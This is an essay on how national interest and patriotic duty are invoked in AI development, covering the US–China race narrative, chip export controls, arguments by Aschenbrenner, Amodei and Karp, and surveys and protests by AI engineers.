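# National interest and patriotic duty as motives in AI development, and their effects on AI safety and compute policy

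## What it means to build AI for the national interest

People who build, finance and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often justify their decisions as good for their country. In the United States, they usually cite the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race that one of them will win. Executives have cited the race when asking for defense contracts, data centers and lighter regulation. Officials have cited it to justify both restricting and allowing sales of AI chips to China.

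The leading AI companies' early announcements stressed benefits to all of humanity. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) dates their turn toward talk of competition between nations to the two years before August 2024. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The advertisement could reflect any mixture of a judgment about what is good for the country, love for it, a wish for it to stand above others, and a defense supplier's business interest.

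### Interest, patriotism, nationalism and framing

The national interest is whatever is good for a country as a whole. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, the political scientist Arnold Wolfers (1952) argued that the phrase means little more than putting the nation's demands ahead of those of individuals, groups within the nation and mankind, and that it lets people give whatever policy they favor an attractive and "possibly deceptive name." One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route between the Great Lakes and the Atlantic. The project was mainly economic, but its supporters talked mostly about its value in wartime, and some opponents replied that an enemy could attack it. People on both sides of the debate over AI chips have likewise found security arguments for their positions.

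Wolfers also noticed that the meaning of the phrase depends on what the speaker contrasts it with. In the 1930s, Americans who invoked the national interest wanted policy to rise above particular business interests. By 1952, they worried that policymakers would sacrifice the nation to the world community. People have both worries about AI. Someone who wants a laboratory to serve the country may mean that it should stop putting its shareholders first, or that it should stop trying to serve all of humanity.

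Even security, the part of the national interest that people cite most in AI debates, can be interpreted in different ways. Wolfers distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to what a country already has, from subjective security, the absence of fear. Nations, and groups within them, react very differently to the same danger. Two officials can therefore agree on every fact about Chinese AI and still disagree about how much the United States should spend, or risk, in response.

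The philosopher Stephen Nathanson defines patriotism as special affection for one's country, a sense of identification with it, special concern for its well-being, and willingness to sacrifice for its good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) largely accepts this definition. Patriotic duty is the obligation that people feel or claim, on the basis of this attachment, to serve their own country as distinct from humanity, an employer or themselves. Being patriotic is different from serving the national interest. An engineer may love the United States and think that racing to build AI would harm it, while an investor with no feeling for the country may back a policy that happens to help it. Duty to country can also conflict with duty to everyone else. Alasdair MacIntyre, who defended patriotism as a central moral virtue, conceded that it might sometimes require a person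 to work for a national enterprise that was not in the best interests of mankind.

Nationalism, in everyday speech, means putting one's own country above others. The philosopher David Miller gives a more careful account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* (2025). Nationalists, on that account, believe that nations are real and valuable, that their members owe each other things they do not owe to outsiders, and that nations have a claim to govern themselves. None of this requires a wish to dominate anyone. Miller also distrusts the habit of reserving "patriotism" for the decent forms of loyalty and "nationalism" for the ugly ones, since patriots too can favor their compatriots at outsiders' expense. (People find it convenient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, to be patriots themselves and to call the other side nationalists.)

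A more useful distinction is between egalitarian and inegalitarian versions of either loyalty. An egalitarian accepts that foreigners should be loyal to their own countries, so an egalitarian American developer has to grant that a Chinese developer owes China the same service. Miller adds that favoring compatriots must stop short of seriously harming outsiders, a limit only some loyalists accept. This limit matters a lot for AI. A developer can want their country to be safe from a rival's AI without wanting it to dominate the rival with its own, although either wish can lead them to build the same data centers.

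National-interest framing presents a choice about AI as a matter of the country's security, power or survival, and it need not reveal what the speaker feels. *Framing*, by the communication scholar Entman (1993), gives the standard definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists treated foreign civil wars as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and commended American support for the other side.

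Framing can change decisions even when the facts are the same. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The program with the certain outcome was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Entman cautions that speakers may frame without knowing it, and that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anybody.

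Werner describes securitization, which is related to framing but stronger. Political scientists use the term for cases where a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the nation's existence to justify measures that would otherwise look extraordinary. It works only if the audience accepts the claim. Werner applies the concept to a 2024 newspaper article by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in which "we" sometimes means Altman and sometimes the United States.

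### What would count as evidence of motive

A national-interest framing in a speech is not enough to establish the speaker's motive, and even critics of the race narrative allow for several. Transformer grants that some of the narrative's advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns, while others are after government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. Werner thinks that companies and investors who profit from geopolitical conflict are mostly motivated by money, but finds in the early writings of Altman and of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, a deep conviction that the winner in AI takes all. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft that is hostile to the industry's lobbying, describes the desire for profit and the desire to support American power as "often intertwined." That seems right,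 so there may be no single answer to whether an executive is sincere or self-interested.

A developer who sincerely wants to serve the national interest and one who invokes it only to win business would use the same words. A statement is evidence of a motive only to the extent that people with the motive are more likely to make it than people without it. Praising the national interest is easy and pleases officials who award contracts and write rules, so an observer should infer very little about a developer's motives from hearing it.

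Costly choices are better evidence. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in October 2023. These are statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or political standing, if they fail to follow through. The researchers wanted to help governments read each other's intentions and those of companies, and they described four ways of paying:

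- tying one's hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test models;
- sinking costs from the start, for example in large testing facilities;
- accepting costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification of AI systems;
- paying up front for something that may earn the cost back, such as research into models that people can interpret.

The same reasoning applies to patriotic duty, whose definition already includes willingness to sacrifice. But a loss that can be recovered is weak evidence of sacrifice. A company that sells its models to the Pentagon at a low price loses revenue this year, but may also improve its chances of winning next year's contract.

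Private statements can also be evidence of motive, depending on who hears them. In 2017, according to New Yorker reporting that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." That is only one official's impression, reported second-hand. Still, although the meeting was private, Altman was speaking to people who worked for the government whose money he wanted. Messages to colleagues from whom the writer had nothing to gain would be better evidence.

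The best test of a patriotic motive is whether a company sticks to it when it conflicts with the company's commercial interest. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, in what Transformer calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind, but each position suited Facebook at the time. On chip exports, Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with other makers of AI models, wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy. Both views fit the companies' commercial interests, so they are weak evidence of motive.

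Arguments that appeal to the national interest may be correct even when the people making them stand to gain. A chip seller can be right about chip sales, and selfless patriotism doesn't keep someone from being wrong about them. Doubts about people's motives are a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but not to reject them unchecked.

### The technology and the policies

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. The boundary moves as models improve, which is why *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or training effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Many versions of the race narrative treat AGI as the finish line.

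Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. AI safety covers the work and rules meant to keep AI systems under control and prevent severe harm from accidents or misuse. The worst of these accidents include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

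### From China's 2017 plan to the events of 2026

American fears of losing an AI race took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, Google employees protested the company's work on a Pentagon project that applied AI to drone footage. That year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which did more than any other body to turn the idea of an AI race into a government program.

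Congress and the executive branch nominated NSCAI's 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several commissioners came from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell computing services to the government; others came from universities, national laboratories and the security agencies. The commissioners adopted seven principles in 2019, which *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) repeated. One was that business leaders and officials must build a "shared sense of responsibility" for the welfare and security of Americans. This was an appeal to patriotic duty, and some of the commissioners who made it were themselves company executives.

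The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report contains all four of Entman's elements. NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) described the problem as a threat to America's technological predominance, the first since World War II, and warned that China could overtake the US in AI within a decade. The commissioners blamed a determined competitor and a US government that was not organizing or investing to win. The moral judgment is clearest in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where Schmidt and Work called the contest "a values competition" and pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression.

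The commissioners recommended that the federal government double its spending on non-defense AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and allied countries to control exports of chipmaking equipment. Schmidt and Work estimated that reviving domestic chip manufacturing would cost perhaps $35 billion. They noted that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips.

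The commission treated safety as compatible with competition. NSCAI called for research and testing to make government AI reliable, a public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and talks with rivals about how AI might destabilize a crisis. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which it considered neither feasible nor in the American interest. Schmidt and Work were also willing to race "together with partners" toward goals such as vaccines. People who have since described AI development as a race have often left out these proposals for safety and cooperation.

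The commission's influence outlasted it. Congress had already written some of its recommendations into the defense act for 2021, according to the preface to NSCAI's report. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, went on to the White House science office, and WIRED traced the key work on chip controls to a group of officials that included him. Schmidt founded a military startup in 2023 to build AI attack drones for Ukraine, which is equally consistent with a sense of duty and a business interest.

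In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on returning to office in January 2025. That summer, his administration published an AI Action Plan whose first line places the United States in a race for "global dominance."

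Events in 2026 showed no single trend. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the military use of the company's models. China's new five-year plan, released in March, mentioned general AI only in cautious terms. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, and according to Axios, they agreed in September to hold them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also cites a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," dated September 29 and subtitled a joint commitment on frontier responsibilities.

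The argument that developers owe it to their nation to build AI first reaches policy through several groups. Researchers and engineers accept or refuse that duty, companies quarrel with their own government over what it requires, and lobbyists and legislators bring the argument into the debate on safety rules. Officials apply it to chip policy. The public hears it from all of them, and so do leaders and developers in China, whose response can make the race more real than it was when the argument began.

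## The argument that developers owe it to their country to build AI first

The argument joins several claims about AI and China to a claim about what citizens owe their country. Its advocates rarely spell out every step. In full, it runs:

1. AI will decide which nations hold power.
2. A country that takes the lead in AI can keep it for long enough to matter.
3. The rival will build the technology whatever one's own country does.
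4. The world would be much worse if the rival led.
5. This developer's work affects which country leads.
6. Citizens owe their country this kind of help.

So a developer who can help their country build the most capable AI first has a duty to do it.

Most of these premises are easy to believe in a mild form, but the conclusion depends on a stronger one. A person could also accept all six and still reject the conclusion, because none of them concerns whether the country could control the AI it built.

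### Three versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in history. By superintelligence he means AI far more capable than any person. He thinks billions of automated scientists could make a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

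Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building power plants and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could hold power permanently by replacing soldiers and police with machines that never rebel. He based his case on the ability of free societies to correct their mistakes rather than on the superiority of American values, and said he didn't know what the right values are. He concluded that American laboratories have "a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military." In the closing essay, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he added that they "must put the national interest first."

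Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in AI, "even just a temporary one," by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's other benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991," in which the democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

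Amodei restated the case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and added limits. He still ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, and he still wanted to arm democracies against it. But he ranked democratic governments second and AI companies, including by implication his own, fourth. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries," which for him rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

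Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to military and intelligence agencies. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe the country a debt and have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend it. They recall that military orders and federal research money helped create Silicon Valley, and that for a time after the Second World War, all of the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. In their account, the industry's engineers later turned to photo-sharing and food delivery while enjoying the protection of a military whose burdens they did not share.

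In April 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book. *The Technological Republic, in brief* calls the obligation "a moral debt" and warns that America's adversaries will not stop to debate whether to build AI weapons but "will proceed." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*, reads this as an answer to the employees who have resisted military work. The Nation (2025) objected that Karp's program would bring Palantir and similar companies billions of dollars of taxpayers' money. It probably would, but that is little evidence for or against his argument.

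Karp's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. An engineer could accept all of it and spend a career improving the Pentagon's software without ever trying to train the world's most capable model.

### Whether a lead would be decisive, and whether it would last

On military power, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The term comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favor racing seldom use it. Amodei, for instance, writes of "robust military superiority."

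The Gulf War is weak evidence for dominance over China, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find hidden submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could disable missiles before launch. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt this in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, because many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI could attack. Amodei isn't sure that nuclear deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. No country has disarmed a nuclear power by surprise, so both sides rely mostly on judgments about technology that does not yet exist.

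Prasad and Welch make a milder, better-supported claim in *AI Race*. They argue that large economies win long wars, and that AI will matter to national power because it will matter to growth. In the Second World War, the United States converted its car industry to make tanks and aircraft, and supplied two-thirds of what the Allies needed. But this history fits poorly with the view that being first is what counts, because Germany and Japan began the war with better technology in several areas and lost to countries that could produce more.

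The argument also depends on the lead lasting. One of Arbel and Tokson's objections to the race narrative is that AI has no finish line. Americans could end the race to the Moon by landing there, but no model ends the competition in AI. Knowledge about AI also spreads, so a leader who speeds up may help competitors speed up too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later.

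Some of the leakage comes from deliberate copying. Developers can train one model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson expect that an all-out race would also increase espionage.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in two technologies, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips. They attribute these leads to the factories, capital and unwritten know-how that each technology requires, and say that advances in AI instead spread through papers, products and employees who change jobs. This explanation is convincing for algorithms, but frontier AI also runs on the chips that lithography makes possible, and Amodei puts China several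 years behind in producing those in quantity. Arbel and Tokson also say that a sustainable American lead may depend on chip design, lithography, data centers and power generation. If so, a patriotic engineer might do more for the country at a chip factory or an electricity company than at an AI laboratory.

Aschenbrenner agrees that AI knowledge leaks, and he expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories became much more secure. If he was right, protecting discoveries would be at least as patriotic as making them.

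Prasad and Welch accept that the race has no end and think the United States must run it anyway. They compare it to the British and German race to build battleships before the First World War. Neither navy could win for good, but each feared being behind at any moment. Prasad and Welch worry that a China that briefly drew level in AI might attack Taiwan before its chance passed. Yet their reasoning can also make an American lead look dangerous, because one of their examples is Japan, whose leaders saw an opportunity to attack the United States in 1941 because they expected their position to get worse.

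The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may soon improve itself. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that within one or two years a model might be able to build its successor without human help. Whoever reached that point first could keep widening their lead over everyone else. Arbel and Tokson answer that technologies usually meet diminishing returns, that the supply of chips and electricity would limit progress, and that competitors would start to catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

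Suppose two countries' AI improves along the same exponential curve, but one country starts six months earlier. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is always four times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is always 64 times as capable. The follower is six months behind in both cases. Self-improvement therefore increases the advantage a short lead gives, but it doesn't lengthen the lead unless the leader also has more chips or interferes with the follower's work.

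The leader would therefore have to use its six-month lead. Arbel and Tokson see only three ways to turn a temporary military lead into a lasting victory: conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Aschenbrenner and Amodei prefer a bargain. In Aschenbrenner's version, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for rules on safety and the spread of weapons. This is far better than conquest, but China would accept only because it could not win. A developer who wants to help the country defend itself, but would not help it coerce another nuclear power, has much less reason to care about a six-month lead.

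### Whether China would build it anyway, and how bad that would be

Palantir states without qualification that America's adversaries will proceed. Aschenbrenner was more careful in 2024. He wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI," acknowledged that it might stifle the technology with regulation, and recommended planning for an all-out Chinese effort anyway. That is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders intend.

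The argument assumes that China will build advanced AI about as soon whether or not Americans hurry. This is false if Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, because every American advance then brings the Chinese equivalent closer. An advocate of racing can't easily claim both that China will copy whatever the United States does and that American restraint would not affect China's pace. Aschenbrenner himself expected soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar data centers to finally get the Chinese Communist Party's attention. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and accuses him of making the dangerous world he describes more likely by presenting it as a matter of national survival.

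The case against a Chinese lead is the most persuasive part of the argument. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears AI would remove this limit. The Chinese government already uses AI in its repression of the Uyghurs, and he thinks the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of anything worse. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, ridiculed him for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. This is a little unfair, because he also warns in the same essay that AI could let a handful of people turn a democracy's weapons and surveillance on its own citizens. But his warning weakens the premise, because the safety of an American lead would depend on the government that held it.

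A race to build AI first could lead to war with China or to AI that nobody controls. Even if a Chinese lead would be terrible, either of these outcomes could be worse.

### Whether one developer makes a difference

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner estimates that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is about to happen, and writes that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years. Something like this could be true of the head of a laboratory, or of a researcher who makes a discovery that others would have missed. It is less likely to be true of most engineers, because if one of them turns down a job at a leading AI company, the company will usually hire someone nearly as good.

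Companies should also be modest about how much their work helps their country. A better model from one American laboratory may change which American laboratory is ahead without much changing the country's position, as when OpenAI overtook Google.

A developer's work can even help a rival country. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to use, and DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, built smaller versions of its reasoning model on them. Meta's engineers helped DeepSeek regardless of how they felt about their own country. Developers who want to serve the national interest therefore have to consider who will use their work, because those who publish the most useful results may be serving that interest least.

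### What citizens owe their country

It is unclear why today's engineers in particular owe the debt that Karp and Zamiska describe. The Cold War contracts went to companies such as Lockheed and Westinghouse, and most of the people who worked on them have retired or died. A 25-year-old engineer benefits from that spending, but so does everyone who uses the internet. It is also unclear why the engineer should meet this obligation by building weapons. Karp and Zamiska complain that Silicon Valley has neglected medicine and education as well as defense, so someone who left an AI company to work on vaccines would seem to meet it too.

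The argument is stronger when it rests on the protection that engineers enjoy now. People who depend on an army and leave all the danger and expense to others are free riders. Palantir applies the same reasoning to everybody by calling for national service to be "a universal duty." But fairness requires only that engineers carry a reasonable share of the burden of defense. They could do that without building AI first, by paying taxes, serving in the reserves or fixing the Army's software.

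MacIntyre offers a deeper basis for the duty in his 1984 lecture "Is Patriotism a Virtue?" He argues that people learn morality from a particular community, find their reasons for being moral in its way of life, and rely on it to keep them moral. Someone who stood outside every community to judge them all impartially would lose what made them moral, so people can't make their loyalty depend on impartial approval. MacIntyre imagines two communities that need the same scarce resource to survive. Impartial morality requires everyone to weigh both communities' interests equally, while patriotism requires each person to side with their own, if necessary in war. If a lead in AI were such a resource, MacIntyre's patriot would have to help secure it.

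But MacIntyre's patriot is loyal to the nation as a project that continues over generations, rather than to its government's plans. His example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed attempt to kill Hitler in 1944. An engineer with this sort of loyalty could refuse to join a national AI program that they believed put the nation itself at risk.

MacIntyre also argues that people who support a country only because it champions some ideal, such as those who backed France in the First World War for the sake of civilization, are loyal to the ideal and are not patriots. Much of Aschenbrenner's argument and nearly all of Amodei's is of this kind. If the United States should lead because it is a democracy, a developer in Paris or Tokyo has the same reason to help it as one in San Francisco, and none of them has that reason if it stops being a democracy. Amodei's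 limits on what democracies may do with AI make sense if the loyalty is to democracy, but they would be harder to justify to someone who thought that Americans simply owe loyalty to America.

Nathanson answered MacIntyre with what he called moderate patriotism. A moderate patriot cares more about compatriots than about foreigners, much as parents care more about their own children, but accepts moral limits on how they treat others. They also support their country only as long as it deserves support. A moderate patriot can fairly easily justify building AI to defend the United States against cyberattacks. Racing to superintelligence is harder to justify, because people in Brazil or Nigeria would share the danger of war or loss of control without having had any say. The moderate patriot would need to show that the race made those people safer, or at least did not expose them to serious harm.

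Cosmopolitans reject the special duty to one's own country. In "Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism" (1994), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people owe their first allegiance to humanity. In her view, they may still give special attention to their own country, because dividing up the work this way is a sensible way to do good. A cosmopolitan could thus agree with Amodei that democracies should lead in AI, provided that this would be best for everyone, including Chinese citizens. But they could not accept that an American lead deserves extra weight because the developer is American.

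### When duty to country requires restraint

Even if a developer owes the country their help and a Chinese lead would be a disaster, it doesn't follow that they should try to build superintelligence first. That depends on whether the United States could control it, and people who disagree about this often share the same concern for the country. The physicist Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls Amodei's strategy "against US national security interests." Arbel and Tokson call it "a race toward a brick wall" to pursue superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it reliably safe.

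Some writers with military backgrounds or military audiences have drawn a similar distinction. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that there are two races. In one, the United States competes with China for economic and military power, and Beall wants the United States to win. In the other, humanity is running out of time to prepare for superintelligence. He warns that confusing the two "invites catastrophe." *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, urges the free world to win the race to AGI but accepts that any winner would still face existential risks.

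Aschenbrenner argues that developers who race now give their country more time for safety later. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure its AI is under control. He thinks a treaty would be too easy to break, because a few months of secret work could bring a decisive advantage.

Whether a better chance of an American lead justifies racing depends on how much racing raises the risk of losing control of AI. In an example with invented numbers, a patriot assigns a score of 1 to an American lead with AI under control, 0 to loss of control, and something in between to a Chinese lead with AI under control. Racing raises the chance of loss of control from 5 to 20 percent. If nobody loses control, it also raises the chance that the United States leads from 60 to 90 percent. Racing is then the better choice only if the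 patriot scores a Chinese lead below 0.5, closer to loss of control than to an American lead. A patriot who scores it at 0.8 should prefer restraint. These scores give no weight to foreigners' interests, so restraint can be the right choice even for someone who cares only about Americans.

Aschenbrenner would object to the assumption that AI is equally dangerous whoever leads, because he thinks China might take less care. That possibility would be a reason to race, but leaks would weaken the case for racing by reducing the lead it is meant to produce.

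His plan also requires somebody to use the lead for safety once the country has it. A two-year lead over China gives an American laboratory no room to slow down if another American laboratory is two months behind, and Arbel and Tokson observe that the top companies change places almost monthly. Those companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. Anyone who builds AI out of duty to the country and accepts Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a lead has as strong a reason to work for such an arrangement as to work on the next model.

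## How far national duty moves AI researchers and engineers

Most people who argue that engineers owe their country help with AI are executives and essayists. Engineers themselves have said less about it. A few surveys, most several years old, have covered engineers' views on military work. Since 2018, some engineers have signed protest letters, resigned or accepted military commissions.

### What they have told surveys

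In a survey published in 2021, 524 researchers with papers at top machine-learning conferences rated their support for AI researchers working on three military uses of AI, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The average was 0.5 for logistics, −0.3 for surveillance and −1.3 for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The respondents seem to have objected more to particular uses of AI than to the military itself, although they had little trust in national militaries to develop AI in the public interest. Their answers don't measure duty, because a pacifist and an officer who thought autonomous weapons unreliable could both have answered −2.

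Aiken, Kagan and Page came closer to measuring duty in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020) because they asked people about their reasons. Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies on behalf of CSET, the Georgetown research center, and 160 replied. When asked about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38 percent were positive, about 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

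When asked for the most convincing reason to do such work, about 65 percent of those who answered wrote something about doing good. The beneficiary they named most often was their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens." But when respondents chose from a list the benefits they personally found compelling, interesting problems came first and access to unique resources second. Just under half chose civic duty, so duty to country was a common motive, but it attracted fewer people than the work itself.

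Civic duty was also the only benefit on the list that people with positive and negative views of working for the Pentagon chose at statistically similar rates. Only 17 people with negative views answered this question, so Aiken and colleagues could have missed a real difference. Still, some people who disliked the idea of working for the Pentagon evidently saw civic duty as a benefit of doing so.

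In this survey, 40 percent of those who already felt positive about Pentagon work said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with only 9 percent of those who felt negative (about three people out of 33). This gives little support to the assumption behind the race narrative that a foreign threat will persuade reluctant engineers to help. Both groups were most likely to say that a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief, would make them more willing.

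Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about using AI to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on the project. The figure was 81 percent when the same work served global relief efforts with allies, and 42 percent when the project would give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets for combat. Willingness varied greatly with the type of work, but did not differ significantly between national and global purposes. If duty to country, as distinct from humanity, had been a powerful motive, the American projects should have been more popular than the global ones. However, each group had only 19 to 27 people, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

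In 2021, RAND, a research organization with close ties to the military, surveyed 1,178 software engineers who were graduates of leading computer science departments, employees of large Silicon Valley companies, or employees of defense contractors. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised, though most accepted a wide range of other military uses. According to ExecutiveGov, more than 75 percent of each group considered Russia and China serious threats, and nearly 90 percent of all participants thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. Military service varied much more between groups than belief in the threat did. Less than 2 percent of the Silicon Valley engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20 percent of those at defense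 contractors.

The people who run AI companies may feel differently from their engineers. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed 111 business decision-makers at AI firms about what they look for in contracts and customers. Contributing to national security was extremely or very important to 73 percent of them, but on average it came last of the six factors he asked about, behind others including quick payment and control of intellectual property. More than three-quarters of the respondents came from firms that had already performed defense contracts, so firms that avoid the military had little influence on the result.

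All these results could be unrepresentative, because only 4 percent of the people Aiken and colleagues contacted replied, and only 1.1 percent of those RAND contacted. Aiken and colleagues found that removing references to national security from the invitation made no discernible difference to the response rate, which is mildly reassuring.

The surveys of engineers' views on military work also predate ChatGPT. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, probably the largest sample so far, but it aimed to find out whether the public debate represents researchers' opinions. No published survey appears to have asked staff at the leading AI companies of 2026 whether duty to their country affects where they work or what they build.

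### From Project Maven to the letters of 2026

In 2017, the Pentagon launched Project Maven to detect and classify objects in drone footage, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in 2018 saying that "Google should not be in the business of war," and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

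Microsoft employees had less success when they asked the company that year to drop its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing project. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had justified the bid as a way to support the people who defend the country and to join the debate about how the military should use new technology. The company stayed in the bidding and won the contract in 2019. Even when technology workers had the most influence, they couldn't count on stopping a company that was willing to make the patriotic case for military work openly.

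Google removed its weapons pledge from its website in February 2025. A year later, its employees became involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to chief scientist Jeff Dean asking Google to set the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. About 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI signed a separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also published a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

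These demands were narrower than those of 2018, when the Maven protesters wanted Google out of the business of war. The 2026 signers asked only for limits on two uses of AI. Someone who believed strongly in helping the American military could consistently have signed "We Will Not Be Divided". Wanting to protect Americans from surveillance by their own government is arguably a form of loyalty to compatriots.

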